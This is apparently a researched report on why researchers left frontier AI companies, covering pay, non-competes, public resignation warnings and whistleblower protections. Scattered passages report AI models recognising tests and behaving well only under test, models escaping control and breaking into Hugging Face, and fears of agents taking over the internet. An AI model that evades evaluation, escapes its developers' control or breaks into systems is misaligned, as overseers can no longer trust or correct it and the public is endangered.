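Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan in August 2026 that colleagues were leaving for cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. They also mentioned sinking morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. A former engineer said another reason was that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

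Publishing had also become harder. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

Other employers and investors also judge researchers by their papers, so a researcher who can't publish loses bargaining power as well as freedom. This makes the two kinds of motive hard to separate, even within a single complaint. The five employees spoke mostly about other people's decisions, and their accounts don't show how much each reason mattered.

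The exits of Shazeer and John Jumper in June 2026 are similarly mixed. Jumper won his Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and DeepMind was moving most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other projects at about the time he left. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. It looks as if he left because his field had lost priority. But Anthropic was five months from listing, and its main business is selling language models, so he wasn't moving to a university-style laboratory.

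Shazeer first left Google because it would not release a product, nearly the opposite of the former engineer's complaint. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Character.AI deal had earned him hundreds of millions of dollars, so another pay package probably mattered less to him than it would to most people. OpenAI could offer him shares before a listing, and also a chance to work on rival models with different colleagues. The public record does not show which of these mattered most to him.

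### Non-compete clauses

How quickly a researcher can accept an offer depends partly on where they work. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor, or starting one, for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since the nineteenth century, except against people selling a business. Since January 2024, California has also banned employers from putting them in contracts. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore resign from one frontier company and start at another within days.

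California companies can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files about Grok. Such a suit requires evidence that the person took something, whereas a non-compete clause applies to everyone who signed it.

British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers also use garden leave, paying people who have resigned to stay away from work. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had imposed paid non-compete periods of up to a year on some staff in London. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees regularly asked him how to escape these terms. In 2023 the government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it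 had not legislated by the end of 2025.

A year is a long time to be away from a field in which companies release new models every few months. It can also cost a researcher money, because a company about to list may grant fewer shares to someone who joins after its price has risen. These terms may help to explain why DeepMind's two-year retention was once almost as high as Anthropic's. Because of them, a London researcher who accepts a rival's offer in January might not start there until the following January, so some of DeepMind's recent losses to competitors may reflect decisions made a year earlier.

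### How companies respond

OpenAI changed its pay rules several times in 2025. In April it cut the cliff on new employees' shares from twelve months to six, and in December it abolished the cliff, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. New hires now take less risk in joining, because they keep some shares if the company dismisses them early, but they also give up less if they leave early. If the engineer in the example left after six months, before the share price rose, she would take $500,000 instead of nothing.

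In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting, OpenAI promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The Verge reported that these ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, paid quarterly over two years. Anyone who leaves loses the remaining payments. In October, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Such a sale removes one reason to resign, the wish to turn shares into cash, but the money also makes resigning easier.

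Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. He said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in the summer of 2025 that matching them would compromise the company's "principles of fairness", because a person whom Zuckerberg happened to pick shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Matching also gives everyone who wants a raise a reason to seek an outside offer.

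Amodei said that several employees wouldn't talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he thought money could not buy. But according to Jackson, at least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, went to Meta. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, but Meta soon made Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new unit.

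Staying at Anthropic also turned out to be the better financial decision for many people. The company was worth $170 billion at the time of Amodei's interview and about $1.5 trillion when it listed fifteen months later. Employees could not have known this in advance, though Benson said Anthropic's rapid rise had been clear for some time. Loyalty to the mission and hope of a large gain would both have led people to stay, so the low number of exits can't show which one kept them there.

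Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about that too. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has asked job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI work for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would be unhappy. Candidates could easily answer this question dishonestly, and Anthropic still competes on pay. It advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for some senior software engineers, and its listing documents describe competition for staff as "exceptionally intense".

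### Where the explanation fits

If pay drives departures, people should move to employers or investors who offer them more, often just after a block of shares vests. The departures from Thinking Machines Lab fit both patterns. Most of the founding members who left went to Meta or OpenAI, and several did so soon after passing the twelve-month vesting cliff. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman said the January exits had "more to do with money than otherwise", but that was an outsider's view and doesn't fit Weng's later exit.

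Funding for new companies also helps explain some exits that began with a disagreement. Tworek said he left OpenAI because there was too little room for the research he wanted to do. Investors then backed his new company, Core Automation, which was worth about $4 billion by June 2026. The funding doesn't explain his dissatisfaction, but it let him act on it without joining another large lab. A researcher with the same complaint but no investors might have stayed and argued.

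Pay explains much less about why people left for lower-paid work or gave up money by leaving. Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI shares, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had fully vested, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Brundage and Adler founded a nonprofit, and Ba returned to a university. Some of them may already have been rich enough not to mind losing money, but a larger offer cannot be what drew them away.

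Even employees who plan to give their wealth away lose by leaving early. Anthropic gives three shares to charity for every one donated by staff who joined before 17 May 2024, up to half of their vested holdings, according to Mint. With the match, a $1 million donation becomes $4 million. An employee who cares only about AI safety could therefore reasonably stay until more shares vest and then fund safety work with the proceeds.

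### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing offers a better test, because its staff can now sell some of their shares. Exits should rise as they sell if money was the main thing keeping them there, and change less if most stay because they believe in the mission.

By early December there was no evidence of a rise in departures, but staff could sell only a tenth of their holdings at first, and many have little to sell. If Kedrosky's estimate of median tenure, published in EconoTimes, is right, and shares start to vest only after twelve months, more than half the staff would own none of the shares from their first grant. Hill.com estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million each, but that figure probably includes many shares that have not yet vested.

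The listing gives the most freedom to leave to the 940 or so people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's earliest employees came from the AI safety community, and that three former employees said Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If exits do rise in 2027, many of those leaving could be safety-minded people who had been unhappy for some time and can now afford to go.

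## What did researchers who resigned with public warnings say, and what followed?

Three researchers who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 published their reasons. Mrinank Sharma wrote about how hard it is to act on one's values, Zoë Hitzig about advertising in ChatGPT, and Jacob Coxon about a race to build AI that improves itself. None of them mentioned pay. Coxon's warning spread much further than the other two. Several chief executives called for slower development within days of it, but such calls had begun before he resigned.

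### Mrinank Sharma

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. On 9 February he posted on X his resignation letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that "the world is in peril". He wrote that the danger came from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also listed work he was glad to have done at Anthropic, including defences against people using AI to make biological weapons and research on why chatbots flatter their users.

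His complaint about his employer took up only a few lines. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society at large and at Anthropic, where he said people constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. In his view, people's wisdom has to grow as fast as their power to change the world.

Pring (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says "world is in peril"* that Sharma planned to study poetry. The letter had footnotes, including one to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of it. The charge of vagueness is fair. Sharma named no decision, model or manager, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic ever gave in to the pressure he described. Leike was much more specific when he left OpenAI in 2024, saying that his team had struggled for computing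 power.

### Zoë Hitzig

Hitzig, an economist, had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why two days later in an essay for *The New York Times*.

She wrote that AI is expensive to run and that advertisements can help pay for it, but she objected to basing them on what people had told ChatGPT. People had confided their medical fears, relationship troubles and religious beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. She warned that using these conversations for advertising could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

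OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to keep those promises in the first version and break them in later ones, because it would come to depend on the revenue. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and later broke both promises. She suggested that businesses that use AI heavily could instead subsidise free access for everyone else, or that an independent body could have binding power over the use of people's conversations.

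This argument depends very little on inside information, since anyone can reason about how advertising revenue affects a company. Outsiders can also test its prediction by comparing OpenAI's later advertisements with the rules it published at the start.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it took safety more seriously. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

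Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but carried on because they believed that no rival would be as careful, so they had to get there first. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

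Coxon was afraid partly because, he told reporters, models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

He was less definite about remedies. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish account of his *Wall Street Journal* interview, reports that he hoped incidents such as OpenAI's July break-in would lead to regulation but was pessimistic about restraining the rivalry between the United States and China.

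### What Coxon knew and what he gave up

ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher. That is misleading, because he had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned. As a pretraining researcher, he would have known how fast the next models were improving, but he would have had much less experience running safety tests or asking managers to act on the results.

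He had worked at Anthropic for four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that none of his shares had vested, because employees must stay six months before any vest. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, however. Those shares would probably lose value if his warning led the whole industry to slow down. They might gain if it damaged only Anthropic, but he had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. His holdings therefore give little reason to suspect his motives. Giving up money, a costly signal in economists' terms, is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right.

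He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would in future have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. His warning about Anthropic was a forecast based on its incentives, much like Hitzig's about OpenAI.

The only hidden facts he claimed to reveal were other people's opinions. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who phrased things sensibly for the press expressed fear in private, which his colleagues were in a position to deny.

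### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Several of them confirmed it, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

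Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied, stressing that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70% unless regulators or the companies stepped in.

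These replies are better evidence than Coxon's post of what safety staff believe, because Hubinger and Marks do the work he had only just started. They also had more to lose, since they contradicted the reassuring tone companies usually adopt before a stock market listing.

However, Hubinger's forecast covered ten years, while Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. But the survey questions had no deadline, and a 10% chance at any time in the future is a much milder forecast than a 10% chance by 2036.

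### Amodei's response

Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the resignation. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, instead quoted an earlier statement that the company was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Dario Amodei replied to Coxon on CNN four days after the post. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon "was calling out the dynamic of the industry as a whole moving too fast", not Anthropic. Amodei was only half right, because Coxon had praised Anthropic as the more aware of the two companies but had also written that neither was acting responsibly.

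NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reported that Amodei no longer liked to give a single probability that AI could kill people. Instead, he said the risk would be very low if the industry took the right path and possibly above 10% if it took the wrong one.

That is compatible with Hubinger's estimate. For example, a 40% chance of taking the wrong path, with a 25% risk of catastrophe on that path and a 1% risk on the right one, would give an overall risk of 10.6%. Amodei emphasizes what companies and governments can still change, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks they are to choose badly, which is the number Coxon was most worried about.

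### The critics

Some journalists thought Coxon had told the public too little. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave no examples of managers ignoring a warning, named no project to stop and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the post "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed no private information, a distinction that also matters in whistleblower law.

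These criticisms are accurate, but they apply mostly to a claim Coxon didn't make. He was saying that the whole undertaking was too dangerous even when companies followed their rules, and much of the evidence for that was already public. He would have needed documents if he had accused a company of breaking its rules. Forlini still saw some value in the post because it might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

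Others doubted the timeline. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That engineer was wrong about the date, and Coxon may be too. Since the summer of 2026, however, the companies have said that AI is speeding up the development of its successors, so the doubt now applies more to extinction by 2030 than to self-improvement.

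The oldest objection to such warnings is that they are marketing. Huamani notes that sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and he left before his shares vested, which supports his claim. The charge is more plausible against executives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that one reading of Amodei's later essay was that it promoted Anthropic before its listing, though Alberto himself took the essay at face value.

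### Attention

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Leike's 2024 post about OpenAI drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). X can count several views from the same person, so Huamani's claim that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight is probably an overestimate.

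Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, said he agreed with Coxon. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found that no earlier resignation or letter had drawn such a fast response from both American parties.

The post clearly caused this attention, but its wide spread had less to do with Coxon than with recent events and public opinion. The OpenAI models that escaped in July had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and given the public a concrete example of AI out of control. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its own models the same week Coxon resigned. Many Americans had also turned against the industry for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said building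 data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

Lichtenberg also points to the "availability cascade" described by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, Coxon's 150 million views are no reason to believe him over Sharma.

### Calls to slow down

The order of events in 2026 is the best evidence of what Coxon did and didn't change.

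| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic calls for slowing or suspending AI development |
| 28 July | Staff of several AI companies publish a letter on pacing development |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow down with the White House |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for a coordinated slowdown |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
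| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down; Altman and Musk agree |
| 29 September | Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Four of these events came before Coxon resigned, so he can't have started the executives' calls for a slowdown. *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), an AFP report carried by ETV Bharat, places Amodei's essay in this longer series.

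In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also gave the two reasons that had convinced him. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

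Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The commitment probably took more than four days to prepare. Coxon may have hastened the announcement and certainly made its audience more receptive, but there is no public evidence that he changed Amodei's mind.

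Amodei wrote that, under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

### Listings and laws

Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an Israeli report, credits Coxon in its headline with delaying a trillion-dollar listing. Altman had told *Fortune* that listing OpenAI in 2026 would be unwise, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety, but the article left open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted the company to announce one it had already planned. The second is more likely, because Nolan reported the day after the resignation that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards 2027.

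In September, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It went ahead with the listing a month later, at about $1.5 trillion. Investors could have lowered their estimates for many reasons, and no public evidence links the lower valuation to Coxon.

Governments mostly declined to slow the industry down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed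 up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg describes him as already working on such a bill, so Coxon gave him an occasion to announce it more than the idea for it. In November, Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI's role in building new AI. He also repeated that he considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

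### Leave or stay?

In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit while Hubinger and Marks chose voice. The largest test of voice had already come in July, when staff of several AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this distinction allowed people to sign without agreeing on how large the danger was.

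On its first day the letter had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted that the total reached 1,324 within days. One estimate from the first evening, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, was that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, but the company had planned to have only 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had 8,000 or fewer in July, at least 4.4% signed.

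This was an unusual kind of voice, because the signatories were hardly defying their managers. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

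They addressed the government because they thought no company could slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is a standard model of this problem. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3. A government fine worth 2 points for racing would reverse this. A company that raced would then get 2 points instead of 3 if its rival slowed down, and −1 instead of 0 if its rival raced. But the fine works only if somebody can detect racing, which is why the signatories asked for technical tools as well as rules.

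With this many signatories, the letter was less direct. Fortune (2026) found it careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories were mindful of an administration that had recently restricted the release of several frontier models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, said the letter was "softpedaling". Coxon and Hubinger both signed it. Six weeks later Coxon stated his views far more bluntly, and Hubinger then did the same without resigning.

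That exchange weakens one argument for resigning, that only people who leave can speak freely. But Hubinger might not have written his reply without Coxon's post, and a less senior employee might not have dared to write one. Hirschman thought that objections from inside an organization carry more weight when managers believe that people might leave, so a company has more reason to listen to the next researcher who objects after one has publicly resigned.

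The case for staying also depends on the job. If Sharma's research team shrinks, Anthropic's models may become less safe without becoming less powerful. A pretraining researcher like Coxon helps make models more powerful, so when he leaves, he stops contributing to what he objects to. The effect is small, because Anthropic can hire someone else, perhaps someone who worries less. But a person who thinks the race is too fast has a better reason to leave pretraining than to leave safety work.

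Amodei makes the case for staying on behalf of the whole company. In what he calls the "race to the top", Anthropic attracts talented people by behaving responsibly, and rivals copy it to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also encourages its rivals to race, and that the safety practices they might copy remain far from adequate.

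People who stay also have money at stake. In September most Anthropic employees held shares that were about to become tradable, and they could not easily tell how much this influenced their judgment that they were more useful inside the company. Coxon urged researchers at the AI companies to stop putting their heads down and "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not ask them all to resign.

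## What may departing staff say about their reasons?

People who leave a frontier AI company are usually free to criticise it in general terms, but they may not publish its secrets, and American law gives them little protection if they do. Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon published opinions and arguments but no internal documents. Until May 2024, though, an employee who left OpenAI and then wrote an essay like Hitzig's could have lost shares she already owned.

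### Contracts and shares

Employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. It covers information such as unpublished test results, model designs and release plans. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding them to criticise the company, even with true statements or opinions based on public information. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in exchange for severance pay.

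Suppose an evaluator thinks her company released a model too early. Under a confidentiality agreement alone, she may write that the company releases models too fast, but not that this model failed an unpublished test in March. If she has also signed a non-disparagement clause, she may write neither. If the company can cancel her vested shares for a breach, she could lose the equivalent of several years' pay.

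A private company can also put pressure on former staff without cancelling their shares. Those shares are hard to sell except in a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell to chosen investors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that control over these sales gives AI companies unusual power over their employees. Anthropic has had less of this power since its shares began trading in November, but OpenAI still has it.

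Confidentiality agreements are easier to defend than non-disparagement agreements, since a leaked model design or security flaw could do real damage. But they make warnings vague. Journalists complained that Coxon named no project and gave no example of a manager ignoring a warning. Readers might not be able to tell from such a post whether its author has damaging evidence.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

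In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares.

Kokotajlo, who later estimated how many safety researchers OpenAI had lost, left in April without signing. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested shares he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that the shares were probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and that he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined.

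Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with similar terms, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed for the entity that held staff shares. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the terms.

Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose the shares he had been ready to give up. He could not have known that when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said.

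Press coverage, more than the law, forced this reversal. Whistleblowers later asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from reporting securities violations to the agency, and an agreement can break this rule even if the company never enforces it.

### The right to warn

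On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all from OpenAI, withheld their names. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

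The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. A company would not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested shares. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

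The fourth request was the most ambitious, since it would have excused some deliberate breaches of confidentiality. It would also have let employees decide when the other channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that someone would decide wrongly.

### What the companies promise now

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest towards meeting the first two requests. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, it promised that no such clause would stop people from raising these concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed.

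In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so, and only after the scandal over its exit agreements. One company, which the initiative has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

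The same article reports that Anthropic has since taken similar steps and that OpenAI has updated its policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that before that update, complaints at OpenAI went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

Much less is known about the other companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI's employees. The campaign did not include Thinking Machines Lab or SSI.

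A published whistleblowing policy may still lack important provisions. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also scored eight companies' policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Only three received any points for provisions specific to AI safety, and none received any for training staff to use the policy.

### Who is protected under California's SB 53?

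California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected AI whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that what employees may report depends on their job.

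Any employee may report a breach of the law itself. A large developer breaks the law if, for example, it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own published safety framework. A developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only "covered employees" may report a danger that involves no breach of law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would almost certainly have qualified. Hitzig, an economist who worked on pricing, probably would not. Coxon may have qualified only in his last week at Anthropic, after he moved from pretraining to safety research.

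The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

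- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in separate conversations over a year, the deaths would not come from a single incident. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a harder case because the models did evade control, but an employee who had foreseen it would also have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

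A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board of reports and responses every quarter.

Outside evaluators are not on that list, so SB 53 does not cover Korbak's communications with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as its reason for dismissing him. It might cover the warnings he says he gave inside the company about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, but only if he reasonably believed the danger met the catastrophic threshold.

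### Remedies, former staff and public statements

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This helps the employee because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Child safety is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the law would probably not have helped her unless she had reported a breach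 of it.

SB 53 covers "employees" and does not mention former ones. Someone dismissed for a report made while employed can still sue, since dismissal is retaliation. It is much less clear whether the law protects a person who first reports something months after resigning. The law also does not explicitly protect public statements, even about an imminent danger, so Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* and Coxon's post on X had no special protection under it.

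Older California law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report violations of any law to a government agency or within the company. It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports, so a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop an employee from telling the state about a crime.

### Criticisms of SB 53

Critics say that the law's 50-person threshold is too high and its penalty too low. The Institute for Law & AI expects the threshold to discourage reports, because nobody can calculate the likely casualties of a new kind of risk. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Supporters can reply that a whistleblower's lawsuit would cost a company far more than the fine.

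The institute sees one advantage in protecting mainly safety staff, since they are best placed to judge a risk and will make better-informed reports. But a narrower group makes it easier for a company to guess who sent an anonymous report, and the law doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify the sender.

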